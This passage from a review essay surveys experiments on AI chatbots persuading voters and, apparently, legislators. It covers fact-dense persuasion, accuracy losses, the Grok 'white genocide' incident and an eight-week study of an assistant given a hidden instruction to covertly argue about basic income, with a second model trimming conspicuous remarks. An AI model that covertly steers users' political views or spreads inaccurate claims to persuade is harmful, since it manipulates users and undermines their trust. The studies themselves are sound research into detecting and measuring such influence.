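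Knowing about the user made the chatbots little more persuasive. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, party and other details. No method of personalisation added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to tailor their arguments, which had no significant effect on persuasion. Removing the detailed advice on how to persuade made no significant difference either. These results make targeting look less dangerous than many people feared. They also mean that a provider with no data on legislators and no special skill in writing prompts could still influence them, if they responded as these citizens did.

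To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### Why facts persuade

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompts, which also included storytelling and appeals to what other people think. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing have both worked for human canvassers, but here they did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

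To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. They predicted the average number of claims for each version of the chatbot from its settings, such as its model, prompt and training. This predicted number accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between versions, and for 75 percent among commercial models. Each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

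The 44 percent refers to differences between versions of the chatbot, not to why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims on its own. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer or more confident, which could account for some of the effect.

The Canadian and Polish experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers randomly told some chatbots to avoid facts. This reduced the gap in preference by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. But the instruction may have made the chatbots worse in other ways. A referee called an early version of the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" during peer review.

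Both studies count against a common theory that partisans dismiss evidence unfavourable to their side. Opponents of a candidate responded to facts in that candidate's favour, at least when a chatbot presented them politely and in private. This is partly good news for a deliberating body, because it suggests that evidence can persuade people who disagree. But a chatbot can make many claims in a few minutes, and few listeners could check them all.

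### How persuasion and accuracy came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent of them as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that increased persuasion tended to lower accuracy. With the prompt asking for facts, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Choosing open models' replies with a reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

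The decline in accuracy looks worse when measured by the number of false claims rather than their percentage. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Someone who prepared for a public meeting with such a chatbot would bring a long list of arguments that included several errors.

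The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one large model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training on successful conversations made open models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive, which is better evidence that persuasion does not depend on errors. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion may therefore come from how developers and campaigners currently pursue persuasion, and a provider that cared about accuracy might avoid much of it. The models tested also dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

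In the election experiments, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidates (Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki) scored lower on accuracy than those that argued for their opponents. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two studies, describes the claims for right-leaning candidates as substantially more inaccurate across countries. That is fair for the United States, but the supplementary tables show a gap of only about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland.

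The American gap appears to extend beyond one chatbot. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to a sample of the participants, and the pro-Trump replies scored lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris ones. In the original experiment, the gap narrowed as the conversation went on. But on the psychedelics question, the yes and no chatbots were about equally accurate. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge.

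Lin and colleagues fact-checked statements with a search-connected model from Perplexity, which scored them from 0 to 100 and might itself have been biased. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers' ratings. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also reviewed its verdicts on 80 statements from the American experiment, and on average they leaned towards agreeing with each verdict.

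The fact-checker's scores mix false statements with one-sided ones. In examples that the researchers published, it gave zero to a paragraph that praised Trump's integrity. It also gave zero to a paragraph that praised Harris's transparency, calling the paragraph subjective and heavily biased. It marked down a paragraph on Trump's education policy partly for leaving out criticism. One-sidedness is a fault in an adviser, but the 22.5-point gap in these scores does not mean that the pro-Trump chatbot told that many more falsehoods. The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive than their rivals, which is consistent with the British finding that errors were probably a by-product.

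### Chatbots compared with advertisements and debaters

A chatbot matters more if it persuades voters better than the methods campaigns already use. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. But comparisons between separate studies are unreliable because the participants and questions differ.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people recruited online. In the first experiment, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that supported it. Compared with a placebo group, the video raised the share of supporters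 by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

The other comparison concerned a higher minimum wage, which the chatbots opposed. It is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the planned video. The researchers substituted an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. By that estimate, an advertisement moved 5.9 percent of people, compared with 13.6 percent for the chatbots.

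The chatbot also got much more of people's attention. A typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, whereas an advertisement lasted a minute at most. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a video once a person has agreed to the conversation, but not that a chatbot persuades more per minute or would win a campaign more votes for its money.

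The second experiment used newer models and had them argue against each person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the largest share of people, 18.7 percent, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is uncertain, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. All the models were more effective when they argued for the liberal position. Different people heard each side, so those who heard the liberal arguments may have been easier to persuade. Safeguards hardly interfered. Claude declined to argue for one side in only one conversation, where it discussed both.

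Chen and colleagues disagree with the two 2025 studies about whether facts make chatbots more persuasive. They reused the British prompt that asks for evidence and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When they analysed the conversations, the use of named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people's views moved. Suggesting practical steps, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly related, although a chatbot may suggest such steps mostly to people it has already persuaded.

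Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. The British team counted claims, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues also tested only two issues, compared with the British team's 707, but they used newer models. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive and another less persuasive is poor evidence for a general rule. The safest conclusion is that dense factual argument was highly effective for the models of early 2025, but models can also persuade in other ways. It may also be the wrong method for getting people to act, since the chatbots' effects on attitudes and on petition signing were almost unrelated in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments.

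Human debaters are a tougher comparison than advertisements because they can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. All the exchanges were in writing, which suits a system that can produce relevant information almost instantly, so the result may not apply to speeches or committee hearings.

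### Would it work on people who had not signed up?

Critics have questioned whether these effects would occur outside a survey. Participants were paid, had agreed to take part, and gave a chatbot several minutes of attention. In the election study, they also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Voters at home can close the chat and will also hear from the other side.

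In the review file that *Nature* published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee argued that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The researchers largely agreed. They added a passage to the article saying that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may respond more strongly than others, and that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, especially supporters of the other side, whose views shifted most. They concluded that its effectiveness in a real campaign remained to be seen. They also did not measure real votes. For ethical reasons, they told participants the purpose of the study before the election to avoid influencing the result.

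Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar concession, doubting that many people would choose long, fact-filled political conversations in their own time. Their participants did stay for seven turns on average, though they could have left after two and still been paid, which suggests some real interest. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education did not change the main results, but it cannot correct for any difference in willingness to talk politics with a machine.

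The number of voters a chatbot reaches could matter more than how far it moves each one. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot moves each user by 5 points but only 2 percent of voters use it, while an advertisement moves each viewer by half a point and reaches 60 percent. The chatbot would shift the average voter by 0.1 points and the advertisement by 0.3. A large effect in an experiment therefore need not mean a large effect on an election.

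The objection has less force when people already use a chatbot for their own reasons. A councillor who opens one every morning to prepare for meetings doesn't need to be recruited into a conversation, and she may not suspect that it favours a side. Knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them could have made participants more resistant, or led them to report the change they thought the researchers wanted. One experiment tested persuasion in ordinary use more directly by following people for eight weeks, with the arguments hidden among other help. Other studies have tested whether warnings about bias protect users.

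The election experiments offer indirect evidence about representatives. Participants who were more involved in politics changed their views less, and those who trusted AI changed theirs more. Most representatives are far more involved than the average voter, so they would probably be harder to persuade on questions they know well. Their political experience may protect them less on unfamiliar technical questions.

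## Eight weeks with an assistant that argued covertly

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people who were using an AI assistant for their own purposes, rather than discussing politics with a chatbot at a researcher's request, as participants in survey experiments do. The researchers gave 3,160 registered American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant slipped in arguments about one economic policy whenever the conversation allowed. Eight weeks of these covert arguments barely changed people's opinions. A single conversation that openly argued the same case had about ten times the effect.

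### The Grok episode of May 2025

The researchers open with a real case of a chatbot pushing a political topic. Early on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that Musk has often repeated and that the South African government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok did this when users asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok's answer was about attacks on white farmers.

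Nearly two days later, the company said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review. It had also blamed an employee in February, when an instruction briefly kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

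The May change failed as propaganda because the replies were obviously out of place. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicted that later interventions would be subtler and more relevant to the conversation. Velez and colleagues built roughly that kind of assistant.

### The assistant and its hidden instruction

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. The assistant offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, much like ChatGPT or Claude, and users could import their preferences from another chatbot. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5.

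For the first four weeks, none of the assistants had instructions about the policy. The researchers paid participants to use their assistant for tasks such as planning trips, checking political claims and looking up economic data, so that they would become familiar with it. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant as a control group. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone could earn four dollars for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

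The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. American politicians have said little about it, so many voters have no firm opinion on it. Similar ideas have had support from both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. UBI also comes up easily in conversations about jobs, household budgets or automation. On the researchers' platform, 1.8 percent of conversations concerned economic problems and another 4.5 percent everyday money and work, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. The choice is also realistic because AI companies have an interest in the subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

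The assistant had instructions to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was to leave UBI out. For example, someone asking how to budget after losing a job might get ordinary advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make gaps between jobs easier to survive. A second model checked each remark. If the remark seemed forced and came in a closing paragraph, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

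### A small shift and a large one

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, including whether the government should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month. The researchers combined the answers into an index on which positive numbers mean movement towards the side the assistant argued for. Participants answered the questions before and after the overt conversation in the survey. The first answers show the effect of the eight weeks, and the second show the effect of the conversation. The table gives the estimates, with the range of plausible values (the 95 percent confidence interval) in brackets.

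| Measure | Covert persuasion over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

For the last row, the researchers treated the $1,500 question as a hypothetical ballot measure and counted neutral answers as votes against it. They chose this calculation after seeing the data, and the covert effect in this row could easily be zero.

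Even the 0.034 figure is barely statistically significant. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, which measures movement only in the direction the assistant argued. If the assistant had no effect, a shift at least this large would occur by chance 2.5 percent of the time under that test. A two-sided test would double that to about 5 percent, the usual cut-off. The seven weekly surveys, which included one of the three questions, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of an effect building up over time.

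### Why so few people met the argument

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps. A voter first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step, but in daily life a campaign has to pay to deliver the message or a chatbot has to find a chance to raise it. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, they found traditional methods much easier to scale. The estimates rest on models from 2024 and early 2025.

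In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, many people in the covert group never saw the assistant mention UBI. The group held 92,308 conversations, and UBI came up in about 3.4 percent of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see one, so they changed the platform for all three groups. They put an economic story at the top of the daily news digest and added suggested questions about the economy and personal finance to the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

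The assistant had few openings to bring up UBI and did not use most of them. A classifier found about 18 conversations per participant over the eight weeks in which UBI might plausibly have come up, but the assistant mentioned it in only 11 percent of them. A less cautious instruction could therefore have reached more people, but with a greater risk that the assistant would sound like Grok. Arguments against UBI were particularly hard to fit in. People whose assistant opposed UBI had an average of 1.8 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 3.0 for people whose assistant supported it.

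Campaigns have also struggled to get people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that texted voters through a chatbot and got replies from 1.7 percent of them. This low reply rate supports Simon's view, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet Democrats outperformed the polls in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect elections.

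### Why those who met it moved so little

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant, including people with whom it never raised UBI, with everyone assigned to the unmodified one. This is the right number for predicting how much a provider would shift its users' views by adding such an instruction. But it averages the effect on people who met the argument with zero effect on those who didn't.

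To separate the two, the researchers estimated the effect on compliers, the people who would have a persuasive conversation if assigned to the covert assistant but not otherwise. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60 percent who saw a mention partly because it counts only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the whole shift came from this 51 percent, their average shift was

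0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD.

The researchers report 0.068 because they worked with unrounded figures. The plausible range runs from zero to 0.136.

The division relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first, the exclusion restriction, is that the hidden instruction changes opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argues its side. If a neutral or hedged mention of UBI also moved some people, the calculation wrongly attributes their shift to those who had persuasive conversations, and the result is too high. The second, monotonicity, is that the hidden instruction prevented nobody from having a persuasive conversation they would have had with the unmodified assistant. This is a safe assumption here because only about 1 percent of the control group had such a conversation.

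If the rarity of persuasive conversations were the only problem, compliers would have moved as far as people in the overt conversation, and the effect on the whole group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. More exposure did not seem to help. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but their opinions moved by about the same amount. The groups differed by only about one conversation, so this comparison is weak evidence of what 20 or 50 would do.

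The most likely reason is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that coached human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An assistant limited to one or two sentences has even less room for information.

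Timing also exaggerates the gap. Participants in the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while the covert group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. In the British study of 707 issues, about two fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD in a month, which is roughly twice the complier estimate instead of five times.

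Results from people with recent openings fit this explanation. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they finished the survey. Among them, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD and the complier effect was 0.14 SD. Among respondents with an opening in the previous seven days, the complier effect was 0.087 SD. These groups depend on how people used the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how quickly each effect faded, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

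### When users raised the subject themselves

The models could change people's opinions about UBI. Before the main study, 1,000 people recruited online talked with one of the two models or, as a control, had an unrelated conversation. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

A side experiment during the familiarisation weeks tested covert persuasion on a topic that users brought up. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers gave the assistants one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One was to argue that social media is beneficial, not volunteer any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant.

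People with the one-sided assistant, which kept its instruction secret, were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media afterwards than people with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The shift came mainly from questions about harm. For eight weeks, people who had used the one-sided assistant were less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

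This effect was about five times the size of the covert UBI effect and about half that of the overt conversation. The researchers did not preregister the side experiment, and the three estimates concern different topics and comparison groups. Still, they suggest that a conversation can persuade people even when its aim is hidden. The assistant was less persuasive on UBI because it had to work its argument into conversations about something else. When people asked about the subject directly, it could give a full answer and choose which evidence to include.

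### What users noticed

Some participants noticed the arguments about UBI. Compared with the control group, people with the covert assistant agreed more that their assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. All four differences are small, between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The overt chatbot's bias was far more noticeable, and its users rated it 1.28 SD more biased than people who had talked with a chatbot about autumn rated theirs.

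Velez and colleagues argue that companies may lose customers if they try covert persuasion. Their evidence is mixed. Participants whose assistant argued covertly said they were less inclined to keep using it, but during the eight weeks they sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant just as much. The payments may have kept them active. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so they were probably more alert to persuasion than ordinary customers.

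Grok raised its topic at every opportunity, and users noticed within hours. The UBI assistant held back, and few people noticed, but it had little influence. To gain more influence, a provider would have to raise its topic more often or argue at greater length, and both would be easier to detect. The researchers point out that outsiders can look for such changes without access to the system prompt, by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. This kind of audit would work best for changes that affect many users. It could miss an instruction that applies only to a few accounts, such as those of one committee.

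### What a determined company could do

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Many people are open to argument about UBI, and opinions on abortion or a well-known presidential candidate would probably have moved less. The payments kept people talking to the assistant, and the changes to the home page encouraged them to talk about money. Outside the study, many people would rarely have given the assistant a chance to persuade them.

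Other features made persuasion harder. The researchers relied only on a deliberately mild instruction. They did not train the models to persuade, although post-training had made open models about a third more persuasive in the British experiments, or give the assistant biased sources about UBI. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust, since some people have used the same chatbot for years. A company that used all of these methods might have a larger effect than 0.034 SD, but the experiment can't show how much larger.

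A small effect could still decide a close vote. If support for a ballot measure rises by one percentage point, opposition falls by the same amount, so the gap changes by two points. A measure heading for defeat by 49.6 to 50.4 percent would then pass. But a one-point rise would require nearly every voter to use the same assistant regularly. If one voter in five used it, the gap would change by only 0.4 points and the measure would still fail. Few people discuss elections with a chatbot. On the researchers' platform, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterm elections, though these were only weeks away.

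### A legislator who asks about policy every day

The first bottleneck would largely disappear for a legislator. Participants in the covert group encountered UBI about twice in eight weeks, because most of their questions had nothing to do with it. A member of a social affairs committee might ask about benefits, pensions and the labour market several times in a morning. The assistant could favour one side without changing the subject, so its answers would not look out of place the way Grok's remarks did in a conversation about baseball.

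The second bottleneck would probably weaken too. The assistant in the experiment could add only a sentence or two about UBI, but a legislator who asks for a briefing on it expects several paragraphs of facts and arguments. Such a briefing is closer to the social media experiment, in which a one-sided assistant moved people by 0.17 SD. Timing may also matter, because a legislator can ask for a briefing the evening before a vote, when its effect would be strongest, whereas a voter might hear an argument in August and vote in November.

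A legislator's political experience and staff offer some protection, but they help least with a technical clause that nobody else in her office has read. In that case, the assistant's briefing may be the only one she gets.

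## Assistants with a political slant, and whether warnings help

An assistant's briefing can favour one side even if nobody has told the assistant to persuade its reader. Researchers have tested political slant from training and from hidden instructions, mostly on Americans recruited online. None of the experiments recruited elected representatives, although one had citizens do a job that city politicians do every year.

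### Obscure policies and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats do two tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each person got a liberal, conservative or neutral version at random and did not know which. The researchers created the slant by adding a hidden instruction to every message to answer from one political side. On a standard test of political views, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 percent and the liberal version on none.

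In the opinion task, people rated two little-known policies on a seven-point scale, asked the chatbot about them, and rated them again. One was a policy conservatives usually favour, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the other was one liberals usually favour, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81 percent of first messages asked what the policy was, and requests for the model's own opinion were rare, at about 6 percent.

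The slanted versions still moved opinions. The table shows how much each one multiplied the odds of a shift towards its side, compared with the neutral version. The figures are converted from the paper's regression coefficients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 in 100 people moved to the right after talking with the neutral version, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives 1.05, which means about 51 in 100 would move.

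| Who usually favours the policy | Participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 2.2 | no clear effect |
| Liberals | Democrats | no clear effect | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | no clear effect | 4.1 |

People's views shifted even when the chatbot leaned towards the other party. Democrats who used the conservative version moved to the right on both kinds of policy, and Republicans who used the liberal version moved to the left on covenant marriage and similar topics. The estimates are rough because each combination of party and version had only about 50 people. For example, the true value for the estimate of 4.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9.

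Republicans who already supported a conservative policy had little room to support it more, which probably explains one of the blanks in the table. The liberal policies have blanks because the neutral version had already moved both parties to the left, leaving the liberal version little to add. Either the neutral version leaned left without any instruction, or plain information made these policies more attractive. The experiment cannot show which, and every study that needs a neutral adviser for comparison has the same problem.

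The second task was closer to a representative's work. Each person acted as mayor and divided a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted this budget to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it, and then made a final decision. This time 48 percent asked the chatbot for its opinion of the budget, while only 20 percent asked for facts. The table shows how people changed their first budget, in percentage points of the total, after talking with a chatbot that leaned towards the other party.

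| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

With $10 million to divide, the average Democrat would have taken $570,000 away from education. Compared with the changes people made after talking with the neutral version, the shifts in education were statistically significant for both parties, as were the Democrats' shift towards veterans and the Republicans' shift away from public safety. The other four shifts were not significant, though both welfare shifts came close.

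A real mayor has voters to answer to and a finance department to consult, and may already have promised the money. The slant was also strong and deliberate, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. Even so, people changed a concrete decision after a short exchange with a model far weaker than today's. The exchanges averaged five messages across the two tasks.

Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify what the chatbots did in the budget conversations. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but they framed the choice differently. The conservative version talked more about security and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version talked more about fairness and a more equitable society.

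About 54 percent of the people who used a slanted version of the chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their views seem to have shifted about as much as the others' did. This is only weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't help, because people may have noticed it when the chatbot pushed hardest against their views.

The paper also suggests that knowing about AI offers some protection, and it recommends education, but the evidence for this is weak. People counted as knowledgeable if they rated themselves as knowing more about AI than the general population. This self-rated knowledge had a statistically significant effect only among Democrats discussing conservative policies. The researchers also describe adding it to their analysis as a control variable, which would show whether knowledgeable people shifted differently overall, but not whether the slant affected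 them less.

### How 31 models compare with politicians and voters

Fisher and colleagues instructed their chatbot to lean politically. Models also lean without instructions, and most studies describe this lean as slightly to the left. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, argue that the small average lean hides large leans on individual issues.

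Researchers asked 31 models to vote on 495 bills as if they were members of the US House of Representatives, to decide 59 Supreme Court cases, and to answer 46 policy questions from a national survey. They then placed the models on the same scales as 551 legislators, the nine justices and 60,000 voters. For the legislators and justices, they used NOMINATE, a method that puts people who often vote the same way close together and those who seldom do far apart.

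How liberal the models appeared depended on whom they were compared with. The models fell between Democrats and Republicans on the main dimension that divides the parties in Congress. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 percent of Democratic legislators. Most models also fell between the liberal and conservative justices. Compared with voters, however, they looked much like Democrats, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

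Differences were larger when the survey questions were sorted by topic. Mistral Nemo, a French model, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Among the eight models examined in detail, Grok was the most conservative on climate and DeepSeek on government spending. Unlike the others, GPT-4o gave answers close to those of strong Democrats on nearly every topic.

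A simple calculation shows how such answers cancel out. Score each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. A model that gives 23 of each on the 46 questions has an average of zero and looks moderate, although it took a side every time. To measure this inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues used the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With only two possible scores, it is

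variance = 1 − (average score)².

The evenly split model has a variance of 1, and a model that always takes the same side has a variance of 0. The median voter's variance was about 0.8, which corresponds to an average score of about 0.45 in either direction, or roughly 72 percent of answers on one side. Strong partisans had an average variance of about 0.6, or roughly 82 percent of answers on one side. The models were on average more consistent than voters, but most were less consistent than any member of Congress.

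"Extreme" may be too strong a word for these results. A yes-or-no answer shows which side a model took but not how extreme its position is. A model that narrowly prefers the conservative option on every gun question gets the same score as one that would abolish all gun laws. The models were also playing a role and had to choose, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into that kind of test. Still, the topic scores are more useful to a committee than an overall average. If Mistral Nemo's advice follows its survey answers, a health committee and a police committee using it would get advice that leans in opposite directions.

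### When people only want information

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether these leanings influence users. They asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. Before answering some of the questions, chosen at random, people had to spend at least three minutes with a chatbot whose answers on that topic had been one-sided. The researchers did not instruct the chatbot to persuade. In two thirds of their messages, people requested information. In about 15 percent they debated with the chatbot, and in 3.5 percent they asked for its position.

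After a conversation, people were 5 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the model had given in the earlier tests. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. It did not differ significantly with people's interest in politics, how much news they followed, or their familiarity with LLMs. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less. Political experience may help people resist influence more when a model is openly campaigning than when they are just looking something up.

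Slant may not account for all of the 5 points. People with a chatbot spent a median of 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 for people without one. The comparison is therefore between advice and no advice, and a balanced adviser might also have changed some minds. Separating the effect of slant from the effect of advice would require a third group with a different source on the same topic.

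In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write either as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction, or with a liberal or conservative framing. Readers then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

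| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The ordinary summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. They also had about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, although Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after people read the text. The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservative readers.

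The result for ordinary summaries is less certain than the news coverage suggested. The researchers found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. Any overall effect must come from at least one of these groups, so the true effect is probably very small, or chance contributed to the overall result. Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard, so although GPT-4o's version led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's, the experiment doesn't show which was fairer.

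In the AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias*, the sociologist Daniel Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound with frequent use. The experiment did not test whether they compound. Legislators who read summaries every day would be the right people to test this on.

### Warning people before they talk

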